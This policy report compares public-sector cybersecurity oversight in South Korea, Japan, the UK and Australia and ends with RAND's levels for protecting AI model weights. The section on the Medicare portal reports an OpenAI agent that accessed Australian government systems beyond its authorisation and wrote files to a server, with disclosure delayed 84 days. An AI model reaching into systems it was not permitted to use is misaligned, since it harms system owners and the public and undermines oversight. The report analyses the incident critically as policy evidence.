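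KISTI's 2017 self-check provides some of the few detailed results available for a research institute. Every month, software checked roughly 400 office computers for ten things, such as a working virus scanner and a strong password. In the second quarter, every department took part, and the average score was 95 out of 100.

The computers scored 100 for Windows updates but 87 for passwords. They scored 76 for removing unused ActiveX programs, old browser add-ons that attackers often exploited. The supercomputing division was among the best on passwords, at 92, while the division that helps small businesses scored 78. KISTI's analysts presumed that password scores lagged because the software regularly prompted users to change their passwords but left them to do it themselves.

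These scores are respectable for the basics, but the check was lenient. The software showed users each problem and prompted them to fix it immediately, which the analysts thought had raised the scores. It also covered only Windows office computers, not the supercomputer or its storage. The figures are nine years old, and they mainly show that a research institute can get several hundred people to maintain basic security on their desktops if it checks every month.

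### Monitoring through KISTI

Most research institutes probably have their closest regular contact with the oversight system through network monitoring. KISTI has run a cybersecurity centre for science and technology since 2005. The centre collects data from the institutes' networks on possible attacks, analyses it in real time and warns an institute when something looks wrong.

In 2019 the centre monitored 144 institutions and collected about two billion records of possible attacks, according to KISTI (2020). From these it identified and stopped 503 hacking attempts. It also ran simulated attacks at 51 institutions and checked 1,026 websites for flaws.

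Institutes share a centre because a small laboratory could not employ analysts to sort through that much data. An attacker who tries the same method on ten institutes is also easier to spot when the same analysts monitor all ten. The centre covers nearly as many bodies as the NIS's yearly evaluation, and it monitors them continuously.

KISTI also reported that the institutes had no hacking incidents in 2019. The interior ministry ranked the monitoring centre first in its category of disaster-prevention projects, which KISTI attributed partly to this record. But the centre could count only the break-ins that were discovered, so others may have gone unnoticed. In 2021, hackers got into the atomic energy and fusion research institutes.

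### An alert at the nuclear control institute

An incident at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), a state body that works on nuclear safeguards and security, shows what happens after an alert. A KINAC employee described it in slides for a nuclear conference, 이 (2021), *사이버보안 사건으로부터 배운 교훈*.

At about 8 p.m. on 5 January 2021, a computer at KINAC tried to contact an address in Bulgaria that hackers had used before. At 10.53 the next morning, about 15 hours later, KINAC received a warning with a case number, the time of the attempt and the two addresses involved. The slides identify the sender only as "the cybersecurity centre", so it is unclear whether this was the centre at KISTI.

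KINAC knew from the alert where to look, but its own staff had to find out what had happened. They traced the connection to a computer used to manage the institute's internet-facing network. A similar computer did the same job on KINAC's separate internal network. The staff compared the programs running on the two computers to find any that were only on the first.

They then disconnected the suspect computer from the office network and linked it to the internet through a mobile phone to watch it safely. The monitoring took a long time because the malware tried to connect only occasionally. An up-to-date Korean virus scanner did not flag the suspicious programs, so KINAC reported them to the scanner's maker.

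The firewall's records showed that the computer had been trying to download a file from the Bulgarian address since July 2020. It had been infected with a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, for at least six months before the alert, and had also tried to reach other machines. It ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting a year earlier, and the investigators called it a blind spot in the institute's management. They also noticed several employees' computers contacting suspicious addresses in other countries, and advised the owners to wipe the machines.

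The monitoring worked, but late. A fifteen-hour delay is reasonable after one suspicious connection, but not after six months of them. KINAC's own firewall records had contained the evidence throughout, but nobody had been reading them. The institute also lacked spare computers, forensic software and an isolated network for the investigation, and needed staff with forensic skills.

In response to the incident, KINAC began analysing its firewall records every week, and each week it found two to five more suspected infections. It cut its firewall rules from about 450 to about 70 and blocked everything the remaining rules did not permit. It required staff to accompany outside contractors in the server room and wrote checklists for testing new servers. It also began redesigning its network to limit the damage from future break-ins.

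These measures are sensible, but a mandatory baseline should already have ensured several of them. The slides don't mention any penalty or a visit by NIS inspectors. The case is unusual because KINAC chose to talk about it. It is a single incident involving what seems to have been a fairly ordinary worm, so it is better evidence of how an institute responds than of whether the monitoring would catch a foreign intelligence service.

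### Two networks for every institution

KINAC had two networks because the NIS required it. For about 19 years, public institutions had to keep their internal work network separate from the one connected to the internet. An attacker who tricked an employee into opening a malicious web page could then infect only the internet-connected network.

Separating the networks seems to have helped at KINAC. The infected computer was on the external network, and its counterpart on the internal network was clean. But the institute had about 400 rules that let data pass between the two networks, and an intruder could potentially use any of those links to cross. After the incident, the institute started to work out which rules were still needed.

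The rule was expensive because institutions had to buy and maintain duplicate systems. Employees typically needed a second computer, or software that imitates one, to use the internet. The burden is greater in research because a scientist may use online databases, download code and work on shared documents with colleagues abroad in one afternoon. Each item has to go through an approved channel before the scientist can use it on the work network.

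Cloud software and generative AI made network separation harder to justify, because both normally run on someone else's computers over the internet. Under the rule, staff could not use generative AI on their work computers. That protected files from careless uploads, but it also gave staff a reason to do sensitive work on the less protected computer, where they could use AI tools.

### Sorting data into three classes

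The new guidelines removed the duty to separate networks, formerly Article 40, on 1 May 2026. They instead describe the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), which bases protection on the importance of the data. The NIS had issued the first full version of the N2SF guidance in September 2025.

An institution first sorts its information and systems into classified (C), sensitive (S) and open (O). It then chooses security controls for each class from a catalogue, which the NIS has expanded from 276 controls to about 300. The controls include limits on who can open data, what administrators can access and which programs can run. When data moves between classes, a gateway checks what the data is and whether it is allowed to cross.

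For example, an institute might put a published dataset in the open class and let staff process it with a commercial cloud service. It might treat an unpublished reactor design as sensitive and keep it on systems with much tighter access. Under the old rule, both would have had to stay on the work network. The NIS has also prepared 11 model arrangements for common situations, such as remote work, so that institutions do not have to design every arrangement themselves.

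This makes better use of a limited security budget, but a file's protection now depends on how its owners classify it, a weakness that Japan's Common Standards share. A separated network protected every file on it, even those that were badly labelled. Under N2SF, an institute that puts a valuable file in the open class may leave it easily reachable from the internet.

Institutions may also feel pressure to classify data as open. Digital Today reports that an executive at Fasoo AI, a security company, expects open data to make up more than 80 per cent of the total at some agencies that serve the public. That might be right for an agency that publishes forms and statistics, but a laboratory's share is likely to be much lower. A laboratory with a share close to 80 per cent should probably recheck its labels.

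### Slow adoption

Most institutions have yet to move to N2SF. In a survey by the vendor SGA Solutions at a security conference in September 2026, 80 per cent of public-sector respondents said they were still considering it (박, 2026, *공공 80% "N2SF 검토 단계"…등급 분류에 고민*, ZDNet Korea). They had more trouble with classifying data and writing operating policies than with the technology. The figure is only a rough guide, because the vendor sells N2SF products and surveyed people who chose to attend a security conference. Those people were probably more interested in N2SF than the average institution.

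Other reports give similar reasons for the delay. Son cites the burden of classification, a lack of money and unclear standards for the documents institutions must prepare. Institutions have also interpreted the three classes differently. *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* (박, Electronic Times, 2026) reports that in May the NIS was drafting a classification guide based partly on the work of NIST, the US standards body. The NIS planned to publish the guide by the end of the year, more than a year after it had asked institutions to start classifying.

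The government is paying for examples that others can copy. The NIS has seven trial projects worth about ₩6 billion this year. *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) has a separate ₩4.5 billion programme, for which it chose six groups of public institutions and security companies in June.

N2SF was still not mandatory in May 2026, when the new guidelines took effect. The NIS encourages it through the yearly evaluation instead. The NIS replaced the evaluation's item on network separation with one on N2SF, worth 5.5 points, and gives an extra point to institutions that have built a working system. These incentives have little direct effect on institutes outside the evaluation.

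Institutions no longer have to separate their networks, but they do not yet have to adopt N2SF, the system meant to replace separation. Most will presumably keep their two networks until they are ready, since that is easier than rebuilding them. The danger is that an institute opens its work network to the internet before it has classified its data and put the new controls in place. Even some large government IT projects have gone ahead without N2SF since September 2025. The NIS is working with the National Information Society Agency, a public body that supports government IT, to build the requirements into projects at the planning and budget stage.

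### What the rules say about AI

Under N2SF, what staff may do with an AI service depends on the class of the data and the controls around it, and there is no general ban or approval. The interior ministry is testing a setup that lets officials safely access generative AI and other internet services from their work laptops. The NIS also plans flexible exemptions from security verification for special-purpose cloud services, including generative AI that handles only open information.

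Draft cloud rules would require systems that hold sensitive or open data to stay in South Korea. The systems and staff that manage the service could be abroad, as long as the NIS could still carry out its security work. This would make it easier for foreign cloud companies to sell to research institutes, but it would also let people outside the country administer parts of a service that holds an institute's sensitive research. The risk to that research would depend largely on what those administrators could access.

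The NIS set up a national AI security centre in February 2025. In the first half of 2026 it studied how about 290 public institutions used and secured AI. It also chose 17 of the institutions that had asked for a security check, and its testers are attacking their AI systems to find weaknesses (red teaming). For December 2026, the NIS scheduled both a guide to help institutions do their own red teaming and a playbook of compulsory security measures for AI systems.

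The playbook could matter a great deal to an institute that trains its own models. But the plans 방 describes mostly concern leaks of sensitive information, the misuse of AI for hacking or weapons, and the safety of openly available models that institutions download, rather than the theft of an institute's own model. Until the NIS says otherwise, an institute assigns model weights to one of the three classes, as it does its other data.

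### Should one secret agency do all of this?

The NIS writes the rules, approves equipment, grades institutions and investigates break-ins. If hackers get into an institute through a product the NIS approved, its investigation may find fault with its own approval. The NIS may well be honest about this, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because an intelligence service has good reasons to keep most of its work secret.

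Combining these roles can also keep a poor rule in place. For years, institutions scored well in the evaluation if they had separated their networks, even if this slowed their research or pushed staff towards unsafe habits. An inspector from a different body might have raised these problems sooner, although separation had benefits and it is hard to say when the drawbacks began to outweigh them.

The NIS also faces long-standing distrust. South Korean courts convicted a former head of the agency for ordering a secret online campaign to influence voters before the 2012 presidential election. People who remember that case may not want the same agency to have wide access to government networks, even if there are good technical reasons for it.

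The argument resurfaced in late 2023, when the NIS proposed an amendment to strengthen its powers, which became the March 2024 decree. Ministries and local governments worried that offensive measures against foreign hackers could cause diplomatic trouble, the Kyunghyang Shinmun newspaper reported in *The government concerns about the NIS’s enforcement ordinance to increase cybersecurity* (2023). They also asked the NIS to make fewer site visits, to stop follow-up checks on whether institutions had fixed their faults, and to give notice before it searched their systems for weaknesses. Yoon Gun-young, a member of the National Assembly, called on the NIS to drop the amendment and accused it of using cybersecurity as a pretext to expand its authority.

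The NIS said that the changes did not infringe on people's privacy and noted that the privacy regulator had accepted the draft. This response addresses the privacy objection but not the complaint about concentrated power. The amended decree includes an article on response measures, so it keeps the idea of acting against attackers in some form.

Some of the objections were self-interested. An institution that knows when inspectors are coming can tidy up first, and follow-up checks are often the only way to learn whether it has fixed anything. The request for notice before technical tests was more reasonable, because a badly run scan can crash an old laboratory system during an experiment. The NIS could give the person who runs the system a few days' warning without telling the whole institute.

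The best argument for having the NIS oversee state research institutes is that, as an intelligence service, it knows more about the attackers than anyone else in the government. This argument is especially strong in South Korea because a civilian regulator without secret sources would struggle to track North Korea's persistent hacking.

But this is a stronger reason for the NIS to advise, warn and investigate than for it to grade institutions, since an independent auditor with security clearance could test whether they follow the NIS's rules. Lawyers and researchers have long wanted a clearer division of labour. 박 and 김 (2013), in *사이버안보 추진체계의 제도적 개선과제 연구*, called for a firmer legal basis for each agency's role in cybersecurity. The 2020 decree gave the NIS's role that basis without separating its functions.

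### The case against yearly checks

A newer criticism concerns how the government inspects, regardless of which agency does it. In October 2025 the interior ministry admitted that hackers had broken into the government's administrative network. In February 2026 the presidential AI committee argued that security checks were inadequate because they took place once a year, or once when a product was new, and mostly examined procedures. Attackers look for weaknesses all year round. The committee also found the yearly drills too scripted to make institutions better at handling a real attack.

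Its strongest evidence comes from the private sector, where several large companies suffered major breaches in 2025 even though they held the official security certificate and had appointed a security chief. The companies might have done worse without the certificate, but the breaches show that an organisation can pass a yearly review and still have serious weaknesses. The NIS's evaluation uses a broadly similar method.

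The committee wants institutions to let well-meaning hackers look for flaws at any time, within published limits, and to fix the flaws they report. This is difficult because South Korean law makes it a crime to enter a network without permission, even with good intentions. The committee cites a 2016 trial by the US Department of Defense, in which 1,410 hackers found 138 genuine flaws in 24 days. The trial cost about $75,000, while the department estimated that a conventional outside audit would cost more than $1 million.

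The comparison slightly favours the US department's programme, because a conventional audit also examines things that outside hackers cannot see. The programme excludes the department's internal networks and classified systems. A similar scheme would help a research institute find holes in its website or remote-login page, which are common ways in. It would help much less with the internal servers where an institute is likely to keep its most valuable files.

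The proposal also leaves the NIS in charge of the public sector. The agency and the science ministry are running a trial with eight public institutions and seven companies, and plan to issue guidelines in 2027. The NIS is also expanding its own checks. In November 2026 it was inspecting more than 2,100 public bodies for exposed servers, vulnerable websites and neglected equipment. The privacy regulator has ordered 58 institutions to run penetration tests at least once a year, starting in 2027, on 387 major systems that hold personal data. No equivalent order protects research institutes' unpublished work.

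## Does meeting a baseline make an agency harder to break into?

Basic security measures probably keep out many ordinary attackers. In Britain, organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme similar to the Essential Eight, made 80 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the measures may account for only part of the difference. Inspections by outside assessors find weaknesses that agencies' own reports leave out, but there is less evidence that agencies then fix them.

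### The evidence from Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. It requires five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's computers. Unlike the Essential Eight, the scheme does not require backups, but the two overlap enough for the British results to be relevant to Australia.

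Pye Tait cites two studies that compared the controls with known security flaws. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such et al., 2015) examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99 per cent of them. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) found 137 different flaws across 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69 per cent of these, partly dealt with 29 per cent and did nothing about 1.5 per cent.

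The second result is less impressive but probably more realistic, because it comes from real firms' systems. But both studies counted flaws rather than break-ins, and an intruder may need only one flaw. The studies show what the controls can do when an organisation applies them properly, and auditors found that many of the Australian agencies they examined had not done so.

Insurance claims are closer to a count of actual harm. The 80 per cent figure comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and uses claims from 2022. In a later speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a British minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to claim, and took this as proof that the scheme works. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* gives the same figure. IASME runs the scheme for the government,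 so it has an interest in a good result.

The 80 per cent figure means certified organisations claim at a fifth of the rate of the others, and the 92 per cent figure means they claim at about a twelfth. The controls are unlikely to have become more than twice as effective in so short a time. A small number of claims or a change in the mix of insured organisations would more easily explain the jump. Pye Tait does not report how many claims the 80 per cent figure is based on.

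### How much is self-selection?

Organisations that seek a certificate may already be safer than those that don't, as Pye Tait's own survey suggests. In late 2023 Pye Tait questioned 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. Holders rated how fully they would have adopted each group of controls without the scheme, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Some probably overstated this, but 26 per cent of holders also used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, compared with 11 per cent of the organisations without a certificate.

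Self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference in claims. If the controls did nothing, certified organisations would already have had to be five times safer than others with the same policy. A smaller head start still matters a great deal:

- If certified organisations would have made half as many claims as the others anyway, the controls cut their claims by 60 per cent.
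- If they would have made a quarter as many, the controls cut their claims by only 20 per cent.

The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. However, many organisations did not simply volunteer. Asked for their main reason for first getting a certificate, 35 per cent of holders said a government contract required it, more than gave any other reason.

St James's Place, a British wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms and reports about 80 per cent fewer security incidents, according to IASME. The partners could not opt out, so the fall is hard to attribute to careful firms choosing to take part. But the figure is the company's own and has no comparison group, and the company also credits other good practice that it introduced through the scheme.

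Pye Tait's survey can't settle the question. It did not try to count successful attacks, because they are rare at any one organisation and victims are often reluctant to report them. It measured opinions instead, and 82 per cent of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait thinks is partly overconfidence. The survey also did not match the two groups on other characteristics.

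A smaller result is relevant to Japan, whose Common Standards mostly cover how to manage information. Of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the technical controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can meet a management standard and still lack basic protections.

Insurance data also has a serious gap for research agencies. Insurers pay for losses that customers notice, such as a ransom or days of lost business. If a spy copies a research file, the agency may never notice, and so never make a claim.

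Australia could produce better evidence by checking whether federal bodies at Level 2 of the Essential Eight had fewer serious incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) already has each body's answers on the Essential Eight, and in 2024–25 it responded to 408 incidents that those bodies reported. Under-reporting could skew the comparison, since only 35 per cent of bodies told ASD about at least half of the incidents they saw. Agencies with good monitoring also notice more attacks, so the best-defended agencies could appear to have the most incidents. ASD also sent agencies 223 warnings about possible malicious activity that year, which might be a fairer measure because they don't depend on what an agency chooses to report.

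### What outside assessors found in Britain

The UK government used to rely on self-assessment, much as Australia does. From 2018 its departments graded themselves each year against minimum standards, and nobody independent checked the answers. From these self-assessments, the Cabinet Office team in charge of government security estimated that 25 per cent of organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the data behind this estimate as limited and subjective.

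In April 2023 the team replaced the old checks with a scheme called GovAssure. A department first describes its essential services and the threats it faces. It then picks the critical computer systems to assess, and agrees with the team whether each must meet a "baseline" or an "enhanced" set of results. The department assesses those systems and gathers evidence. An independent assessor reviews both and recommends improvements, and the team and the department agree on a plan to make them.

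In the first year, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The assessors found several fundamental controls in a poor state across departments, which were weak at keeping track of their equipment and software, watching for attacks and planning how to respond. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

According to the National Audit Office, the reviews also showed that departments had largely overestimated their own security, and that the weakest tended to overestimate it most. This is some of the best evidence against relying on self-assessment. If Australian agencies behave the same way, the worst-defended ones give the least reliable answers to ASD's survey.

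Private companies have had similar surprises. Marl International, a British lighting manufacturer, told Pye Tait that when it assessed itself for basic Cyber Essentials, it already met about 90 per cent of the requirements. When it moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessor found things that were not quite right, and the company fixed them. An unnamed large business said the scheme had alerted it to 500 to 600 machines that were at the end of their supported lives.

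GovAssure still leaves many systems unassessed. Departments choose which systems to assess, and most chose between one and three. The scheme also excludes old legacy systems, because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments had at least 228 of these in March 2024, and officials rated 63 as high risk. A similar exemption for research agencies would leave out many of the ageing computers that run laboratory instruments.

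It is less clear that GovAssure has made departments safer. They had agreed improvement plans by August 2024, but three months later the Cabinet Office team had not asked for progress reports. Some departments had cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities, and in several, more than half of the cybersecurity posts were vacant. Departments also lacked fully funded plans for 53 per cent of their legacy systems. The National Audit Office reported only six months after the first round ended, which was too soon to find much improvement. But departments also need staff and money to act on an assessor's report. At the time, the Cabinet Office team mainly gave guidance rather than orders, though the government's January 2026 plan has begun to change that.

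Putting off this work can be expensive. Criminals attacked the British Library, a major research institution, in October 2023. The National Audit Office says too little investment in technology and security made the attack worse. The library had spent £600,000 on direct costs of the attack by March 2024, and it was still rebuilding its systems a year after the attack.

### How the inspection systems compare

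An inspection is more believable if the inspector is independent and tests the machines. An agency is more likely to act on the result if the public sees it or if a bad result has consequences for the agency. None of the four countries' systems is strong on all of these.

| Country | Who checks | Depth | What the public learns | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mostly the agency itself; ASD and the ANAO examine a few | Survey answers, with tests at a few agencies | Anonymous yearly totals, plus audits that name agencies | Criticism if auditors choose the agency; no fine |
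| Japan | IPA, with private auditors, for research institutes | Management audits, plus simulated attacks on selected systems | No pass rate; occasional totals from the Board of Audit | Possible criticism in the minister's evaluation |
| South Korea | The agency itself, then NIS inspectors | Site visits, apparently based largely on checklists | Grades, with little detail | Up to 0.6 points in the management evaluation, for some bodies |
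| UK (GovAssure) | The department itself, then an independent assessor | Review of evidence on a few chosen systems | Totals in the National Audit Office's report | An improvement plan |

Japan's arrangement looks best suited to research institutes, since outsiders inspect them and sometimes try to break into their systems. But Japan publishes so little that nobody outside the government can tell whether the inspections have improved security. South Korea links results to something managers care about, but its yearly evaluation leaves out most research institutes. Australia has the weakest routine checks but publishes the most informative material, so its poor results may partly reflect its greater openness.

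No study appears to have compared similar agencies with and without inspections. The closest thing to a test is ASD's quarterly scans and the reports it sends to agencies. In the year to May 2025, protection against forged email became more common, and the share of email servers with effective encryption rose from 35 to 52 per cent. But the share of web servers with effective encryption fell from 35 to 32 per cent, which ASD attributes mostly to getting better at finding poorly protected servers. Even so, agencies received the same kind of report on all three measures and improved on only two, so regular measurement helps but doesn't guarantee action.

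### How little direct testing ASD does

These scans cover only what is visible from the internet. ASD has programmes that go much further, but in 2024–25 it carried out only seven detailed assessments of agencies' maturity and two threat hunts. Australia had 194 federal bodies at the time. The hunts were on "priority Australian networks", and one or both of these may not have belonged to federal bodies.

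ASD has good reasons to concentrate its hunts on a few agencies, since specialists are scarce and a small tribunal needs less attention than the Department of Defence. ASD also ran 478 targeted scans for serious new flaws across the economy, up from 365 the year before. But a research agency not on ASD's priority list may go many years without an expert looking inside its network.

ASD also offers active vulnerability assessments, which are designed with state attackers in mind. Its staff imitate a sophisticated intruder inside an agency's network over a long period and try to stay hidden. This tests whether the agency's own staff would notice a spy, which a list of installed controls cannot show. ASD reserves these assessments for high-priority customers and does not say how many it carried out in 2024–25.

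### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. In June 2026, one model accessed Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching the cost of Australian public healthcare, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

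OpenAI said the model reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side found evidence that it reached patients' records. The Guardian reported that the agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

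The portal was partly public and the known damage was small, but the slow disclosure caused much of the concern. Albanese dated the access to 18 June, and OpenAI told Services Australia about it on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and eventually reported them through a general email address.

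The government therefore seems to have learned about the intrusion 84 days later from an email sent by the company responsible, and a spy would not have reported it. Level 2 of the Essential Eight requires agencies to analyse the logs of internet-facing servers promptly, but Services Australia may still have had little chance of noticing, since many people download statistics from the portal and the agent's activity may not have stood out.

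The incident is weak evidence about the Essential Eight because ASD does not publish individual agencies' grades. Services Australia may have met Level 2 in June or fallen well short. Its predecessor, the Department of Human Services, was one of the few agencies to pass an ANAO audit of the earlier Top Four, but that was in 2017 and against an easier standard, so the result is of little use for judging a portal in 2026.

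### What the government's review concluded

The Australian government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also commissioned a wider review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered how to strengthen agencies' systems and whether the rules for AI companies were adequate.

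PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the existing fundamentals of cybersecurity remain essential. It said agencies should also use AI more in their own defence, replace old technology, put fewer systems on the internet where possible, and keep moving data into secure central stores.

Some of this goes beyond the Essential Eight, which covers how to secure an internet-facing server but not whether the server should face the internet. For a research agency, taking a valuable system off the internet could improve security more than reaching a higher maturity level. A few central stores are easier to guard than hundreds of scattered servers, but an intruder who gets into one may find much more there.

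PM&C was more critical of how the government handled the incident. The government's procedures work for attacks by malicious hackers, but officials had not designed them for an AI system that breaks in without anyone intending it to. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early enough. PM&C also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it called the company's later cooperation constructive.

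The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November 2026. Several of them concern AI companies rather than agencies' defences:

- The government should exchange information and staff with the leading AI developers, and encourage them to do safety research in Australia.
- It should consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time, and explore legal protections for those that disclose incidents and near misses.
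- Officials should consider changes to the criminal law, including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits the government to very little. But Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, Bot Mutiny reports. With faster reporting, Services Australia would have learned of this intrusion weeks earlier, but that would not help against a foreign intelligence service, which has no reason to report its own intrusions.

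### Would good practice stop a state?

Good security practice would probably stop most ordinary attacks, including criminals' AI-assisted attacks, as long as the AI tools mainly speed up familiar methods. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop ordinary attacks, which the NCSC likens to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked", according to Pye Tait.

However, most agencies fall short of good practice. Only 22 per cent of Australian federal bodies reported reaching Level 2 in 2025, so many of them could be breached by attacks that are preventable in principle.

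A high success rate also means less against an attacker who wants one particular agency. Suppose an agency's defences stop 99 per cent of attempts. A criminal who tries 100 organisations with similar defences can expect to get into about one, and most of the organisations are safe. A state that makes 100 attempts on the same agency has a much better chance of getting what it wants. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is:

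1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real break-in attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a method usually fails for the same reason, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. But a state can change its methods, wait for a new flaw or approach the agency through a supplier. AI tools may also reduce the effort each extra attempt takes, which would favour an attacker with a single target.

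ASD says that even Level 3 will not stop an attacker who invests enough, and Cyber Essentials does not cover advanced, targeted attacks.

Basic controls still help against a state. Intelligence services also use leaked passwords and unpatched servers, because these take little effort and don't reveal their better methods. Closing those routes forces a state to work harder, and it may take risks that expose it. That will protect files of moderate value, because the state can find easier targets elsewhere. It is much less likely to protect something that only one agency has and that a foreign government badly wants.

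## What would it take to protect model weights?

Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service takes much more than good general security. The owner has to keep the weights in a few isolated places, limit how much data can leave, and control everyone who works there. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. RAND considered the top level impossible to reach at the time. Organisations may now be able to run finished models at that level, but nobody has shown that researchers could keep developing new ones under the same restrictions.

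### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies and four others had done so in the past. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also studied published accounts of real break-ins. They then listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, often through a software flaw
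- stealing or guessing someone's login details
- breaking the system that controls access, for instance through a weakness in its encryption
- going around the defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacking the AI software, or learning about the model from its answers
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection
- entering the building or planting a device in it
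- tampering with something a supplier provides
- bribing, threatening or planting an employee

RAND found evidence that people had used most of these methods in real attacks. It included a few others because experts thought them likely or knew of secret cases.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic security. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 per cent. Bribing an employee scored 1 for amateurs, 4 for the class that includes criminal syndicates and 5 for the most capable states. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for the syndicates' class and 5 for those states. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for leading intelligence agencies.

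RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each level. For example, if criminal syndicates had more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with a method, the level meant to stop them includes a defence against it. RAND adjusted the lists of defences after further rounds of comments from the experts.

### Five levels for five classes of attacker

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it.

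| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Access controls and logs for the weights, multi-factor authentication, software updates within two weeks where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for access, a penetration test by outsiders, security staff on call at all hours |
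| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, restricted ways of using them, background checks, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while in use, about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or purpose-built secure hardware, armed guards, no one working alone, very few trusted suppliers |

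The SL4 attacker can run more than 100 such operations a year, while the SL5 attacker reserves its greatest effort for a handful of targets. RAND defines systems at the first four levels as ones that can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for an organisation at SL2. An SL2 organisation may keep out most hackers but still lose its weights to one dishonest engineer.

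The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should protect the weights even if all the others fail, because states collect zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot patch. An owner has to assume that some of its defences contain such flaws.

Protecting model weights takes a large security team. At SL3, the team has at least two dozen members or 5 per cent of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. At SL4, it has roughly 100 members, at least ten of whom should have first-hand experience of hacking by capable states. Most research institutes would probably struggle to hire such a team to protect one model.

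RAND describes its lists as benchmarks, not a complete standard. An organisation can reach the same goal by other means, but extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. For instance, excellent software security won't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### Newer work on the top level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

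In the draft's design, the company does its most sensitive AI work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Researchers can run many experiments outside the enclaves, so the strictest rules apply to a small part of the company.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff must move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train a model across several sites, because the computers normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link could be secured against a state attacker, and say evidence on this could change the rule.

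According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), an organisation that only wants to run a trained model can already build an SL5 data centre with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. But the centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The idea still needs a practical test, and RAND wants detailed designs and prototypes next.

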